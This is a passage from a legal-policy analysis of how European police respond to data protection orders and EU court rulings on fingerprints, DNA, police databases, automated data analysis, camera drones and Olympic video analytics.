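The Greek police acquired handheld devices that would let officers check faces and fingerprints when verifying people's identities in the street. Homo Digitalis asked the Greek data protection authority to examine the plan, and by 1 April 2020 the group was publicly urging the authority to respond. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the challenge succeeded. The ministry responsible had not consulted the authority, carried out an impact assessment or clarified which law permitted the checks.

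A force that had taken these steps in advance, as the LED requires, would have discovered the missing legal basis before it signed a contract. Instead, a small group of volunteers and lawyers noticed the problem because the purchase was public. If the police had added face matching to an existing database through a software update, nobody outside the police would have seen it.

The French cases concern databases that police use every day. The CNIL inspected the national fingerprint file, the FAED, in 2019 and sanctioned the interior ministry on 24 September 2021. It found that police held data that the file's decree did not allow, kept prints for longer than permitted and protected the system poorly. They also held about seven million paper fingerprint cards without a legal basis. Courts often failed to report acquittals and dropped cases, so prints that should have been erased stayed in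 the file.

The CNIL cannot fine the French state. It issued a public reprimand and ordered the ministry to correct most of the faults by 31 October 2021, but gave it fifteen months, until the end of 2022, to get rid of paper cards that the police should never have kept. Sorting or shredding millions of cards takes time, but a person whose prints were among them did not benefit from the decision until the police reached her card.

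On 17 October 2024 the CNIL reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over a second national file, the criminal records database known as TAJ. The main fault was again that prosecutors and courts did not reliably report acquittals and dropped cases, so people still appeared as suspects years after a court had cleared them. Officials consult this file when they vet applicants for some security jobs, and police use its photographs for facial recognition. The ministries had until 31 October 2026 to correct the file.

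The second decision suggests that the first had not changed how the courts and the police exchange information, at least not beyond the fingerprint file. A ministry ordered to delete a category of records can do it once, but getting every court to report every acquittal depends on thousands of clerks. Software would make the reporting routine, but a reprimand gives the ministry little reason to pay for it.

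In these cases, police gave up a free trial at once, an unreliable airport system within weeks, and records in a central database only after long deadlines. This pattern is plausible because an order disrupts a force's work more when its officers depend more on the system. But it rests on a handful of decisions, and the severity of the breaches varied along with the dependence.

### How typical the cases are

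Journalists, campaigners or an indiscreet interview brought most of these cases to light. Only the French files came under scrutiny through routine inspection. Police who use software discreetly, with no public contract and no leak, are less likely to appear in a published decision, so these decisions cannot be used to estimate how common unlawful use is.

Clearview gives some idea of how much the published decisions leave out. The company offered free trials to police around the world, and BuzzFeed News reported in August 2021 that police and other public bodies in 24 countries outside the United States had used it. Supervisors in far fewer countries have published decisions against a police force over its use. Some of the others may have found nothing serious, settled the matter with a letter, or never investigated.

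The selection also creates a bias in the opposite direction. When police correct a fault as soon as the supervisory authority points it out, no decision follows, so a collection of published sanctions will make police look more resistant to correction than they are.

For these reasons, the cases are more useful for testing general claims than for establishing them. The Clearview case is a counterexample to the claim that larger fines produce more compliance, at least when the company is out of reach. The Finnish case is a counterexample to the claim that police ignore supervisors without fining powers. But we can't infer how long an average order takes from one fast Belgian order and several slow French ones. The supervisors' answers to the Commission are a better source for frequencies. Nearly all the decisions described here fall outside the 18 limiting orders that the EDPB counted, because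 they are older or took a different form, such as a reprimand.

### Europol and the law that followed

Europol is subject to its own regulation instead of the LED. Its supervisor is the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions and agencies. The Europol case shows what can happen when an order affects a system that police consider indispensable.

National forces send Europol large datasets, such as the contents of seized phones and servers, and ask it to analyse them. The regulation allowed Europol to process data only about certain groups of people, such as suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses. To comply, the agency had to work out which group each person belonged to and delete data about anyone who fit none of them. It did not always do this, and kept large datasets without a time limit for sorting them.

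The EDPS began an inquiry on its own initiative in April 2019 and formally admonished Europol in September 2020. Europol took some measures, but the EDPS considered them insufficient. On 3 January 2022, 32 months after the inquiry began, the EDPS ordered Europol to sort any new dataset within six months of receiving it and erase whatever remained unsorted. Europol had twelve months for the data it already held.

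The amended Europol regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, before the twelve months were over. It gives the agency 18 months to sort a dataset and lets it extend the period to three years. Transitional provisions also let Europol keep using data it had received before the change, if the country that supplied the data confirmed that it needed them for an investigation. Europol could therefore keep much of the data that the EDPS had ordered it to erase.

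The Commission proposed the law in December 2020, more than a year before the order, so the law was not simply a response to it. But the EDPS had already admonished Europol by then, so legislators knew that the existing practice was probably unlawful. They could have given Europol more time for future datasets only, but they chose to protect the old ones too.

In September 2022 the EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul the transitional provisions, arguing that they undermined its independence by reversing a decision it had already taken. A year later the court dismissed the case as inadmissible because it found that the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal position. The court did not decide whether legislators may cancel a supervisor's order in this way, and the EDPS appealed.

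The legislators have a good argument. Six months may be too short to sort the contents of thousands of encrypted phones, and in a democracy parliaments decide how long police may keep data. But a supervisor's order is much weaker if police can expect a new law before the deadline.

National governments have less freedom to change the law on live facial recognition than the EU had with Europol. The EU could amend Europol's regulation because it had written that regulation, but a national parliament cannot amend the AI Act. National parliaments have more freedom to change the rules on police databases and, until December 2027, on searches of recordings.

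## Rulings of the EU Court of Justice and what changed afterwards

When a supervisor objects to a police database, legislators can change the law that governs it, as the EU did for Europol. National parliaments cannot overrule the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on what the LED means, but they can leave their own law unchanged. In January 2023 the Court held that the LED does not let police take fingerprints and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence. Bulgarian police were still doing so more than three years later.

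### How a question reaches the Court

Suppose a woman sues the police because she thinks they took her fingerprints unlawfully. If the outcome depends on what the LED means, the national judge can pause the case and send questions to the Court of Justice, which is called a reference for a preliminary ruling. The Court interprets the LED. The national judge then decides the case, and the Court's answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to a note in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026). Lower courts may choose whether to refer a question, but courts of last resort must normally do so unless the answer is already clear.

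References to the Court on the LED came slowly because states were late with their national laws and few people know what data the police hold about them. Most of the biometric cases began with people who knew the police wanted their data, because an officer asked for their fingerprints and they objected.

National proceedings also take years. Czech police took a man's fingerprints and a cheek swab in January 2016, and he sued that March. The Prague City Court waited until 2022 for the Constitutional Court to rule on the same police law in another case. The city court then ruled in his favour, the police appealed, and the Supreme Administrative Court referred the case to the Court of Justice in January 2023. The Court of Justice answered in November 2025, nearly ten years after the swab, and the case went back to the Czech judges.

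The EDPB considers the recent case law only the beginning of a gradual clarification, and thinks more references would help. Nine rulings cover most of the ground so far:

| Case | Date | Country | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-180/21 | December 2022 | Bulgaria | Which law applies when prosecutors use old case files to defend a damages claim? | The GDPR |
| C-205/21 | January 2023 | Bulgaria | May a law make police take biometric data and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence? | No, police must assess each case |
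| C-333/22 | November 2023 | Belgium | Can a person go to court after the supervisor has checked her file for her? | Yes |
| C-118/22 | January 2024 | Bulgaria | May police keep a convicted person's biometric data and DNA until death? | Not without regular reviews and a right to erasure |
| C-548/21 | October 2024 | Austria | May police search a phone over a minor offence? | Yes, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority |
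| C-80/23 | November 2024 | Bulgaria | Can a judge assess strict necessity in place of the police? | No |
| C-57/23 | November 2025 | Czechia | May a law let police take and keep such data with no maximum period? | Yes, if they assess each case and review storage regularly |
| C-371/24 | March 2026 | France | May police take fingerprints and photographs from every suspect without giving reasons? | No |
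| C-312/24 | June 2026 | Bulgaria | Which law covers investigation data in a police officer's personnel file? | The GDPR |

### Taking fingerprints, photographs and DNA

Bulgarian law requires police to photograph, fingerprint and take DNA from anyone they register as accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. A person under investigation for taking part in a criminal group refused. According to Agence Europe's *EU law does not allow for systematic collection of sensitive personal data*, the police asked the Specialised Criminal Court to authorise force, and that court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

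The CJEU (2023) held in C-205/21 that an accusation alone does not make collection strictly necessary, which Article 10 of the LED requires. The category of intentional offences covers many acts regardless of their seriousness. Police must therefore verify and demonstrate that they need the data in the particular case and that a less intrusive measure would not be enough.

The ruling left Bulgarian judges unsure of their role. Nikiforov (2024), who studied Bulgarian police practice, found the rules on judicial review ambiguous. The Bulgarian court made a second reference in the same case, asking whether the law could stand if a judge assessed strict necessity whenever police asked to use force. In C-80/23 the Court answered that police must make the assessment themselves. A judge sees only the people who refuse, so if the judge's check were enough, everyone who complied would go into the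 database without any assessment.

The Czech law is milder because it allows police to take such data but does not require it. The man who sued was a deputy minister. According to MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní prezidium)*, he had used his influence to get a subsidy approved for an association he knew did not qualify. A court later gave him a suspended sentence. He argued that the police had taken his fingerprints, DNA and photographs without considering whether they needed them.

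In *JH v Policejní prezidium* (2025), the CJEU accepted a law of this kind on the condition that police decide case by case. Czech administrative courts already required police to consider the seriousness and circumstances of the offence and the person's record and personality. Such case law can form part of the legal basis if people can find it and foresee how it applies, but the legislation itself must still make clear the aims, the types of data and the purposes.

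The title of *ECJ: Indiscriminate Collection and Unlimited Storage of Biometric and Genetic Data Permissible* (2026), an article in the European criminal law journal eucrim, overstates the result. The Court accepted that the Czech statute could stand, but it did not give police a right to take DNA from every suspect. The Czech courts still had to decide whether police had strictly needed the DNA of the man in this case.

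The French case began in May 2020, when Paris police detained a climate activist for organising a demonstration without notice. He told them who he was but refused to let them take his fingerprints and photograph. A court acquitted him of the offence that had prompted the request but fined him €300 for the refusal, which is a separate crime in France.

The Court held that reasonable suspicion is not enough to justify collecting biometrics, and that police must tell the person why they strictly need the data. The reasons can be brief, but without them a suspect cannot judge whether to go to court. A judge's later review does not make up for missing reasons, as eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* points out. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment* (2026), a state may punish a refusal even if it never convicts the person of the original offence,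 but only if the collection was strictly necessary and the penalty is proportionate. The activist's €300 fine therefore depends on whether the police had a good reason to want his fingerprints when he had already identified himself.

### How long police may keep them

Another Bulgarian had received a suspended sentence for false testimony and was later legally rehabilitated, which removes the legal effects of a conviction. The police refused to delete the record because Bulgarian law provided for keeping such data until the person died. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU*, the Court objected mainly because people with convictions are not all equally likely to be involved in further crime.

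The CJEU (2024) decided case C-118/22 as a Grand Chamber of fifteen judges, which it reserves for important cases. It ruled that a state need not set a date by which police must delete all the data. The state can instead require regular reviews, provided that police erase the data once they no longer strictly need them.

The Czech ruling added two rules that affect many older databases. If someone's legal position changes in a relevant way, for example through an acquittal, police must review the record within a reasonable time. They also cannot keep data they collected lawfully before the LED if collecting them would break its principles today. The Commission had argued that the Czech question on collection was inadmissible because the police had taken the samples in January 2016, but the Court disagreed because they were still storing the results after May 2018.

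### Seeing one's own police file

In 2016 a man in Belgium needed security clearance to help set up an event in Brussels. The authorities refused because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He wanted to know what the police had recorded about him, but Belgian law let him ask only through the police supervisory body. That body told him only that it had made the necessary checks.

Article 17 of the LED allows a supervisor to give only a minimal reply after checking a person's file. In C-333/22, the Court held that a supervisor who closes such a check takes a binding decision, so the person must be able to challenge it in court. Where the supervisor may give only the minimal reply, the judge must be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind the decision. Otherwise, someone with a false entry in their file would depend entirely on a check whose result they never learn.

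### Searching a phone

In 2021, Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel. Police seized the recipient's phone and tried to unlock it without asking a prosecutor or judge and without telling him. He learned of the attempt only while challenging the seizure in court. The offence carried a maximum of one year in prison.

In C-548/21 the Court held that the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) applies even when police try and fail to get into a phone. The Court recognised that a phone can reveal almost everything about its owner's life, but it did not limit searches to serious crime because it thought this would let too many offences go unpunished. Instead, it set three conditions. Legislation must define the offences or types of offence precisely enough, a court or independent authority must approve the search beforehand except in justified emergencies, and police must inform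 the owner once that can no longer harm the investigation.

The European ruling confirmed a reform that Austria had already begun because its Constitutional Court struck down the rules on seizing phones in December 2023. Since January 2025, police have normally needed a judge's approval.

### The border with the GDPR

In C-180/21, Bulgarian prosecutors had collected data about a man as a possible victim of a crime and later used them to prosecute him. They also referred to files about him when defending against his claim for damages. The Court treated the change from victim to accused as a new purpose under the LED, which allows the new use if a law authorises it and it is necessary and proportionate. The GDPR applied to the defence against the damages claim, because prosecutors defending a civil lawsuit are not investigating crime.

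The Court made the same distinction in June 2026 in the case of a police officer whose employer refused to promote him because he had been a suspect in an investigation. The investigation was suspended and he was never charged. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-312/24 / Judgment* (2026), the GDPR covers the note in his personnel file, even though it came from another department of the same authority that investigates crime. The employer may keep the note if a clear, foreseeable and proportionate legal duty requires it.

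### The test for strict necessity

The Czech judgment contains the Court's fullest account of strict necessity. Together with the French and Bulgarian rulings, it gives the following test for taking and keeping sensitive data:

1. A law must set out the aims of the processing, the data and a specific purpose. "Fighting crime" would be too general.
2. Police must check that ordinary data, such as a name or an address, would not achieve the purpose just as well.
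3. The purpose must be important enough, for example because the offence is fairly serious.
4. When police take data from a suspect for future identification, they must consider the offence and its circumstances, any links to other cases, and the person's record or profile.
5. They must take no more than they need. With DNA, they should consider using only the sections that reveal nothing about ethnicity or genetic disease.
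6. They must tell the person their reasons. If she sues, they must prove strict necessity to the court and cannot rely on unpublished internal rules.
7. They must review the data regularly and erase what they no longer strictly need.

A legislature can leave the assessment to police or write criteria into the statute, as long as the criteria satisfy the same conditions.

The strict necessity test is more flexible than it sounds. The Court noted that collecting biometric data and DNA may be strictly necessary even in a case of economic crime, for instance to find out whether a suspect with ties to a criminal organisation was involved in other offences, or to identify someone who might flee. Because the reasons can be short, a police force could try to comply with a tick-box form. That would still be better than no record, because a supervisor could compare a hundred forms and notice that they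 all give the same reason.

### Applying the test to France's face database

The French criminal records database, TAJ, contains millions of photographs, which the code of criminal procedure allows police to search with facial recognition. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected a challenge to this in April 2022, nine months before the Court of Justice first interpreted strict necessity. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the Conseil d'État considered the software strictly necessary because nobody could compare so many pictures by hand. They object that French courts confuse strict necessity with mere usefulness.

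The later rulings support their objection. Police should ask whether other kinds of data, such as a witness statement or a payment record, would identify the person equally well. The Conseil d'État instead compared two ways of searching the same photographs. By its reasoning, the software becomes more necessary as a force collects more photographs.

The rule that lets police use the software sets no minimum seriousness for the offence. An officer may have a strong case for searching TAJ to identify a man filmed during a murder, but a weak one if the man was filmed stealing a bottle of perfume. If only the officer's judgement distinguishes these cases, France needs another rule requiring officers to assess each search and record their reasons for it.

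Many of the photographs may also have been taken without proper justification. The French judgment implies that police who routinely photographed suspects did not establish strict necessity for each picture. The Czech judgment makes it hard to justify keeping such pictures just because they are old. Police might still be able to show that they strictly need a particular photograph now, for example because the person has since committed serious offences.

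Compliance is weakest on data storage. Police must re-examine a record when a suspect's legal position changes, but French police cannot do this for acquittals that courts and prosecutors failed to report. In its 2024 decision on the police database TAJ, the CNIL also found a large backlog of requests for access, correction and erasure.

On this evidence, individual searches of TAJ could pass the test, but the database as a whole probably would not. The Court of Justice has not ruled on police face searches, and it might accept safeguards in French practice that the regulations do not mention.

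### Bulgaria after four years of rulings

By May 2026, more than three years after C-205/21, the Bulgarian government had not proposed any amendment to fix the faults the Court had found in its two police registration cases. Police were still collecting biometric data systematically, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, and EDRi asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings over it. The Commission opened proceedings against Bulgaria in July, but they concern the rules on people's data-protection rights.

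Bulgarians who refuse to be fingerprinted should now have a better chance in court, because judges must follow the Court's interpretation, but most people probably do not refuse. Police officers can hardly be expected to stop taking fingerprints while a national statute still requires them to, so only parliament can resolve this for everyone, by changing the statute.

### Belgium after its ruling on access

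The Belgian police supervisor reported to the EDPB that it still had to give applicants the same bare reply. People can challenge it in court, as C-333/22 requires. But the supervisor concluded from the judgment and the Advocate General's advisory opinion that Belgium should give people direct access to their police files. In 2025 the Brussels Court of Appeal held that only the legislature could make that change.

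The appeal court had a reasonable argument. National judges must set aside a rule that conflicts with a clear provision of the Directive, but direct access also requires someone to decide which police body will answer requests and when it may refuse. Until parliament does so, however, the people the ruling was supposed to help must keep using the old procedure.

In another field, the storage of phone and internet records, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) report in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* that Belgian judges struck down two entire laws after Court of Justice judgments of 2014 and 2020. Parliament passed a third law in 2022. The Constitutional Court upheld most of it in 2024 but referred questions on other parts to the Court of Justice. In September 2026 the Advocate General proposed finding several of the 2022 law's rules contrary to EU law,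 according to the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

The outcome depends partly on the kind of court that hears the case. A constitutional court can annul a statute, and parliament then has to write a new one if it wants to keep the power. An appeal court's ruling on one man's request for his file may not require the legislature to do anything.

### What changed elsewhere

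The Commission asked supervisors whether the Court's recent rulings on sensitive data had changed their approach to complaints. Three said no, mainly because their national laws had not changed or because the judgments did not match their cases. One said it had applied the case law to a police body that had not shown that its processing was strictly necessary. Nine had issued no decisions on complaints about sensitive data, often because nobody had complained.

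Waiting for the legislature is a questionable reason for a supervisory authority not to act, because the duty to set aside conflicting national rules binds administrative authorities as well as courts. An authority that finds Article 10 clear enough could order police to assess each case now. But it would risk a lawsuit, and supervisors with small teams may prefer to spend their time on other work.

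German lawmakers had not yet taken account of C-205/21 when Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues studied Hamburg's law as an example of the regional police laws. Before the Court of Justice answered, Czech courts had already told police to assess each case. In 2022 the Prague City Court ordered police to erase the deputy minister's data, but the police appeal then suspended the matter.

It is too early to judge the effects of the French ruling. In EDRi's *The Court of Justice of the European Union condemns France’s police profiling* (2026), the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net called it a scathing condemnation of France. Eucrim expects the ruling to end routine collection after every arrest, which it calls standard in many countries. Bulgaria's record suggests this may not happen quickly.

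### Did rulings on other data take effect faster?

In November 2022 the Court struck down an EU rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their public registers within days. They could act this fast because the ruling had removed the EU requirement to keep the registers open, and a website's operator can block access in an afternoon.

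Latvia kept publishing similar information under another law. Its online register showed the name, personal identification number and contact address of every shareholder in a public limited company, and anonymous users could download the data in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders went to the Latvian Constitutional Court, citing the 2022 ruling. In September 2026 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such publication without any condition on access, such as proof of a legitimate interest (CJEU, *Das Unionsrecht verlangt nicht die Offenlegung von Informationen über sämtliche Aktionäre*, 2026). *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) presents the judgment as a continuation of the 2022 case.

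It took nearly four years and a separate lawsuit for the Court to extend its reasoning from one kind of register to another. The French fingerprint case came a little over three years after the first Bulgarian one. Although the GDPR applies directly in every member state, the Latvian shareholders still had to go to court. The Dutch and Luxembourg closures were probably quick mainly because they were easy to carry out and no police force wanted the data.

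### What nine rulings can say about 27 states

Five of the nine rulings came from Bulgaria, one each from Austria, Belgium, Czechia and France, and none from the other 22 member states. Bulgarian police law may be unusually poor, but Bulgarian judges may also be unusually willing to refer questions to the Court. If suspects in another country always give their fingerprints without protest, or judges there consider the law clear, the same practice can continue without a case ever reaching the Court.

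The rulings show what the LED requires everywhere it applies, but they cannot show how many states break it. Governments therefore submit arguments even in cases about other states' laws, as Ireland, the Netherlands and Poland did in the Czech case.

Applying a ruling to a different national law still takes judgement. The Bulgarian law obliged police to collect data from accused people, the Czech law permitted it, and the French law covered suspects. A government could use each difference to argue that the previous ruling did not apply to its own law.

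National laws on live facial recognition will probably differ in similar ways. The AI Act also requires strict necessity, so judges are likely to start from these cases. If C-80/23 applies by analogy, a judge's authorisation will not excuse police who never assessed for themselves whether they needed the search. The Court may take a long time to settle the point, since the Czech reference alone took 33 months.

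## Earlier national laws for police algorithms and drones

Courts in Germany and France can review a statute itself, sometimes before police have used it, so they have dealt with new police technology faster than the Court of Justice dealt with fingerprints. Before the AI Act applied, Germany had to rewrite laws on software that analyses merged police databases, and France had to rewrite laws on drones with cameras. France also experimented with software that analyses live video.

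### Database analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

Police forces usually keep case files, custody records and vehicle checks in separate systems. An officer who wants to know how a suspect is connected to a witness has to search each system separately. Software such as Gotham, from the American company Palantir, joins the systems and displays links between people, addresses and events. Police in the German state of Hesse use a platform of this kind, hessenDATA, and had been using it thousands of times a year.

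Section 25a of Hesse's police law allowed officers to analyse stored data automatically, after assessing each case, either to prevent crimes on the list for which phone tapping is also allowed or to avert certain dangers. Hamburg had an almost identical provision, but its police had never used it.

The civil liberties organisation GFF challenged the Hesse law together with the Humanist Union, a local data protection group and a forum of computer scientists. It filed the Hamburg complaint in November 2020 with a journalists' union and other associations, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. The judges admitted only the objection that the crime-prevention purpose set too low a threshold. On 16 February 2023 they upheld that objection against both states.

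The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis for the prevention* (2023) summarises the court's reasoning, which treats automated analysis as two separate intrusions on informational self-determination, the first being the reuse of data. Police may use old data as a lead if the same authority is doing the same task to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the data must give them a specific lead on a comparably serious crime or threat. Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

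The second intrusion is the new knowledge the software produces. A man might have reported a stolen bicycle, later witnessed a fight, and once lent his car to a cousin whom police were watching. Each entry is harmless, but a program that joins them could present him as a suspect's associate. The Court considered that such analysis can come close to a full profile of a person and can lead police to suspect innocent people.

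The intrusion becomes more serious as the software uses more data and more complex methods, makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate, and produces links that are harder to retrace. A legislature can therefore choose between restricting the software and restricting the occasions for using it:

| What the law lets the software do | When police may use it |
|---|---|
| Intrude seriously, for example by combining any data by any method | To protect life, physical safety, liberty or something of similar weight, where there is an identifiable danger |
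| Intrude less, because the law limits data and methods | To prevent crimes of at least considerable weight, where there is an identifiable danger; a weaker threshold may be enough if life or something similar is at stake |
| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only locate dangerous places | Under the ordinary rules on reusing data |

In German police law, an "identifiable danger" requires facts that already point to a particular kind of harmful event and to the people likely to be involved, but the harm need not be imminent.

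The two laws fell into the first row of the table but did not meet its conditions. They did not limit the data or distinguish likely offenders from people with no connection to crime. They allowed any method, including self-learning systems, searches for statistical anomalies and predictions about how dangerous someone is. Hamburg had tried to exclude such uses by writing "data interpretation" instead of "data analysis", but the Court found the new term too unclear to limit anything.

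Hesse argued that its practice was narrower than its statute, because officers always started from a crime that someone had committed or probably committed. The judges replied that this practice did not require an identifiable danger. The fact that software for unlimited analysis did not yet exist didn't help Hesse either, because the judges assessed what the statute permitted. A legislature therefore can't defend a broad power in court by pointing to the limits of current software.

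The legislature may leave details to the administration if it sets the essential limits itself and requires the authorities to document and publish the rest, so unpublished police guidelines would not be enough.

Hamburg's provision became void at once. Hesse could keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on much stricter terms. Police needed a factual basis for suspecting that someone had committed a particularly serious offence, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, physical safety or the security of the state. An officer had to explain this in writing each time. The analysis could not include information from phone tapping, undercover agents, long-term observation or similarly intrusive measures. Hesse probably got more time because its police, unlike Hamburg's, depended on the software.

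### What the German states enacted next

On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced a legal basis for the state's planned system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). He presented the judgment as confirmation that such analysis is possible in principle. Hesse amended section 25a that summer, before the deadline, and Bavaria's new power took effect in August 2024. Baden-Württemberg's police signed a contract for Palantir's software in early 2025, before the state parliament passed the law allowing its use that November.

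Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia have also amended their police laws, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues. Of the four states they describe, all but Hamburg use platforms built on Gotham. They found no German provision on discriminatory effects, and none on how accurate data must be before police analyse it, apart from the LED's general rule. These gaps matter because the Court named error and discrimination among the factors that make analysis more intrusive.

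German authorities also argue that the LED's restrictions on automated decisions do not apply to these platforms, because the software only prepares decisions that officers take. This argument may not hold after the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that, under the similar GDPR rule, producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the person who decides relies heavily on it. The same reasoning may apply when an officer searches a flat mainly because the software shows a link.

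The new German statutes are better in one respect, because they had to respond to the Court's threshold. It is less clear that they make the software's results more reliable. By mid-2025, civil liberties lawyers had challenged the Bavarian law in the Constitutional Court as well.

### Drones over Paris

From 18 March 2020, Paris police flew a camera drone every day to enforce the first Covid lockdown. No law, decree or ministerial order authorized the flights. Press reports revealed them in late April, and two associations, La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'homme, asked an administrative court to stop the flights, but the court refused.

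The associations appealed, and on 14 May, the day before the hearing, the police wrote down rules for the flights. Drones were to stay at 80 to 100 metres, film in wide angle without zoom and carry no memory card. In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 18 mai 2020* (2020), the judge accepted that flights under these rules would not seriously violate anyone's privacy. But the drones had a zoom and could fly lower, and no technical safeguard prevented officers from identifying people. The judge therefore found that the images were personal data, that the LED applied, and that French law required a ministerial order or decree issued after an opinion from the CNIL. The judge ordered the State to stop the flights until it either adopted such a text or made identification technically impossible.

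The police chose the technical option, adding software that blurred people in the video before it reached the command room, and went on filming demonstrations. La Quadrature du Net sued again, lost again in the lower court and won on appeal. In its *Décision du 22 décembre 2020* (2020), the Conseil d'État pointed out that a drone has to film people clearly before a program can blur them, so the police were still collecting personal data. It ordered them to stop flying drones over demonstrations until a legal text authorised the flights.

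The CNIL had begun its own inquiry in April 2020 with a letter that the Interior Ministry did not answer. According to the CNIL's *Délibération SAN-2021-003 du 12 janvier 2021* (2021), a police station outside Paris and gendarmes in the south-west had also flown drones during the lockdown. Paris police had also used theirs to watch drug dealing and illegal street races. Inspectors had the police make a test flight and found that they could identify people in the video. They learned that engineers could reverse the blurring, although this was laborious.

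The ministry had no legal basis for its camera drones, had made no impact assessment and had not properly informed the public. It told the CNIL that drones had become an undeniable operational necessity and that it would not give them up, even temporarily. The CNIL reprimanded the ministry and ordered it to fly camera drones only under a legal framework. The CNIL cannot fine the State, and it also could not back this order with the penalty of up to €100,000 a day that other bodies face for ignoring one.

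### Two drone laws

The French Parliament was already working on a law that included provisions on drones. Sixty members of either chamber can refer a newly adopted law to the Conseil constitutionnel, which decides whether it is constitutional before it takes effect. Both deputies and senators referred this one, and on 20 May 2021 the Conseil struck down the drone provisions (*Loi pour une sécurité globale préservant les libertés*, 2021).

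They did not object to police drones as such. Their concern was that drones can film a great many people anywhere and follow them unnoticed, so the law needed special safeguards. According to the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2021-834 DC du 20 janvier 2022* (2022), none of the law's weaknesses was unconstitutional alone, but together they were. Parliament adopted a second law on 16 December 2021:

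| Matter | First law | Second law, for public-order policing |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Any offence, however minor; for municipal police, any order by the mayor | Six, such as preventing terrorism, securing gatherings likely to cause serious disorder, and rescue |
| Duration | No maximum for national police | Three months, renewable; for a gathering, only as long as it lasts |
| Area | No limit | What the purpose strictly requires |
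| Number of cameras | No cap | A cap in each authorisation and in each département |
| Last resort | Only in some situations | Not in the text |

La Quadrature du Net (2021) conceded that the new law stated some purposes more precisely, but argued that it still lacked most of the missing safeguards and was worse in some respects. The judges mostly disagreed with the group, but on 20 January 2022 they accepted part of its case and upheld the main provisions on three conditions. A prefect, the government's representative in a département, may authorise drones only if less intrusive means are unavailable or would seriously endanger officers. Renewal requires proof that drones are still the only way to achieve the purpose. The law banned facial recognition on the drones themselves, and the judges added that police may not run it on the images afterwards either.

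The judges also struck down two parts of the law. One would have let police fly drones for up to four hours in an emergency after only informing the prefect, and the judges found that it was not limited to precise and particularly serious cases. The other was a five-year trial for municipal police, which covered every sports or cultural event in a town, whether or not anyone expected trouble.

The government had consulted its data protection supervisor, the CNIL, which gave opinions on both laws at the drafting stage, according to the CNIL's *Les caméras aéroportées (notamment les drones)* (2025).

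### The second law in use

The government issued the necessary decree on 19 April 2023, almost three years after the first court order. The judge refused to suspend it a month later, according to the Conseil d'État's *Emploi de drones à des fins de maintien de l'ordre* (2023).

The Conseil d'État decided the full case at the end of 2024. Its *Décision du 30 décembre 2024* (2024) records that the challengers relied heavily on the LED. They argued that images of a demonstration reveal political opinions, so Article 10 applied, and that the decree in effect presumed strict necessity. Two of them asked the court to refer questions to the Court of Justice, but it dismissed the case instead. The Conseil d'État's *Use of images recorded by drones for upholding law and order* gives the main reasons: a prefect must assess each use, police may not use facial recognition or link the images to other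 files, they may keep images for only seven days, and anyone affected can challenge an authorisation urgently in court.

That last safeguard was tested on 9 September 2025, the day before blockades planned across France by a loosely organised movement called *Bloquons tout* ("Let's block everything"). On 8 September the prefects had authorised a helicopter camera, which falls under the same rules as a drone, over Paris and the seven surrounding départements. Lawyers' and magistrates' unions objected that filming such a large area could not be strictly necessary, and that the authorisation's late publication made it difficult to challenge.

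In the Tribunal administratif de Paris' *Ordonnance du 10 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge let the flight go ahead because nobody could predict where uncoordinated groups would act, the authorisation lasted one day, and police had undertaken to film only where they were deploying officers. These grounds are reasonable, but police could justify a larger area when they had less precise information about the protest. As a result, the limit on area, one of the second law's main improvements, permitted surveillance of a region of 12 million people.

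The French case did not prevent a similar one in Belgium. In 2025 police in several Brussels municipalities began a pilot project using drones to prevent offences and antisocial behaviour. The Belgian human rights league complained that there had been no impact assessment, and the country's police oversight body later found the flights illegal, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report.

### Video analysis and the Olympics

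The French government asked parliament for a law before using software to analyse camera footage. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse live video at sports, leisure and cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, fires, weapons, people on the ground, dangerously dense crowds and vehicles going the wrong way.

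The law prohibited facial recognition, any other biometric processing and automatic links to other files. The software could only draw an operator's attention to a scene, and no decision about a person could be based on an alert alone. A prefect had to authorise each use. The experiment was to end on 31 March 2025, after an independent committee had evaluated it. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the scheme, adding that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as its conditions no longer hold.

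The evaluation committee, led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, found that performance varied greatly with task and location. The software was fairly good at noticing people or vehicles in forbidden areas. It was much weaker at recognising abandoned objects and fires, and had trouble with crowds.

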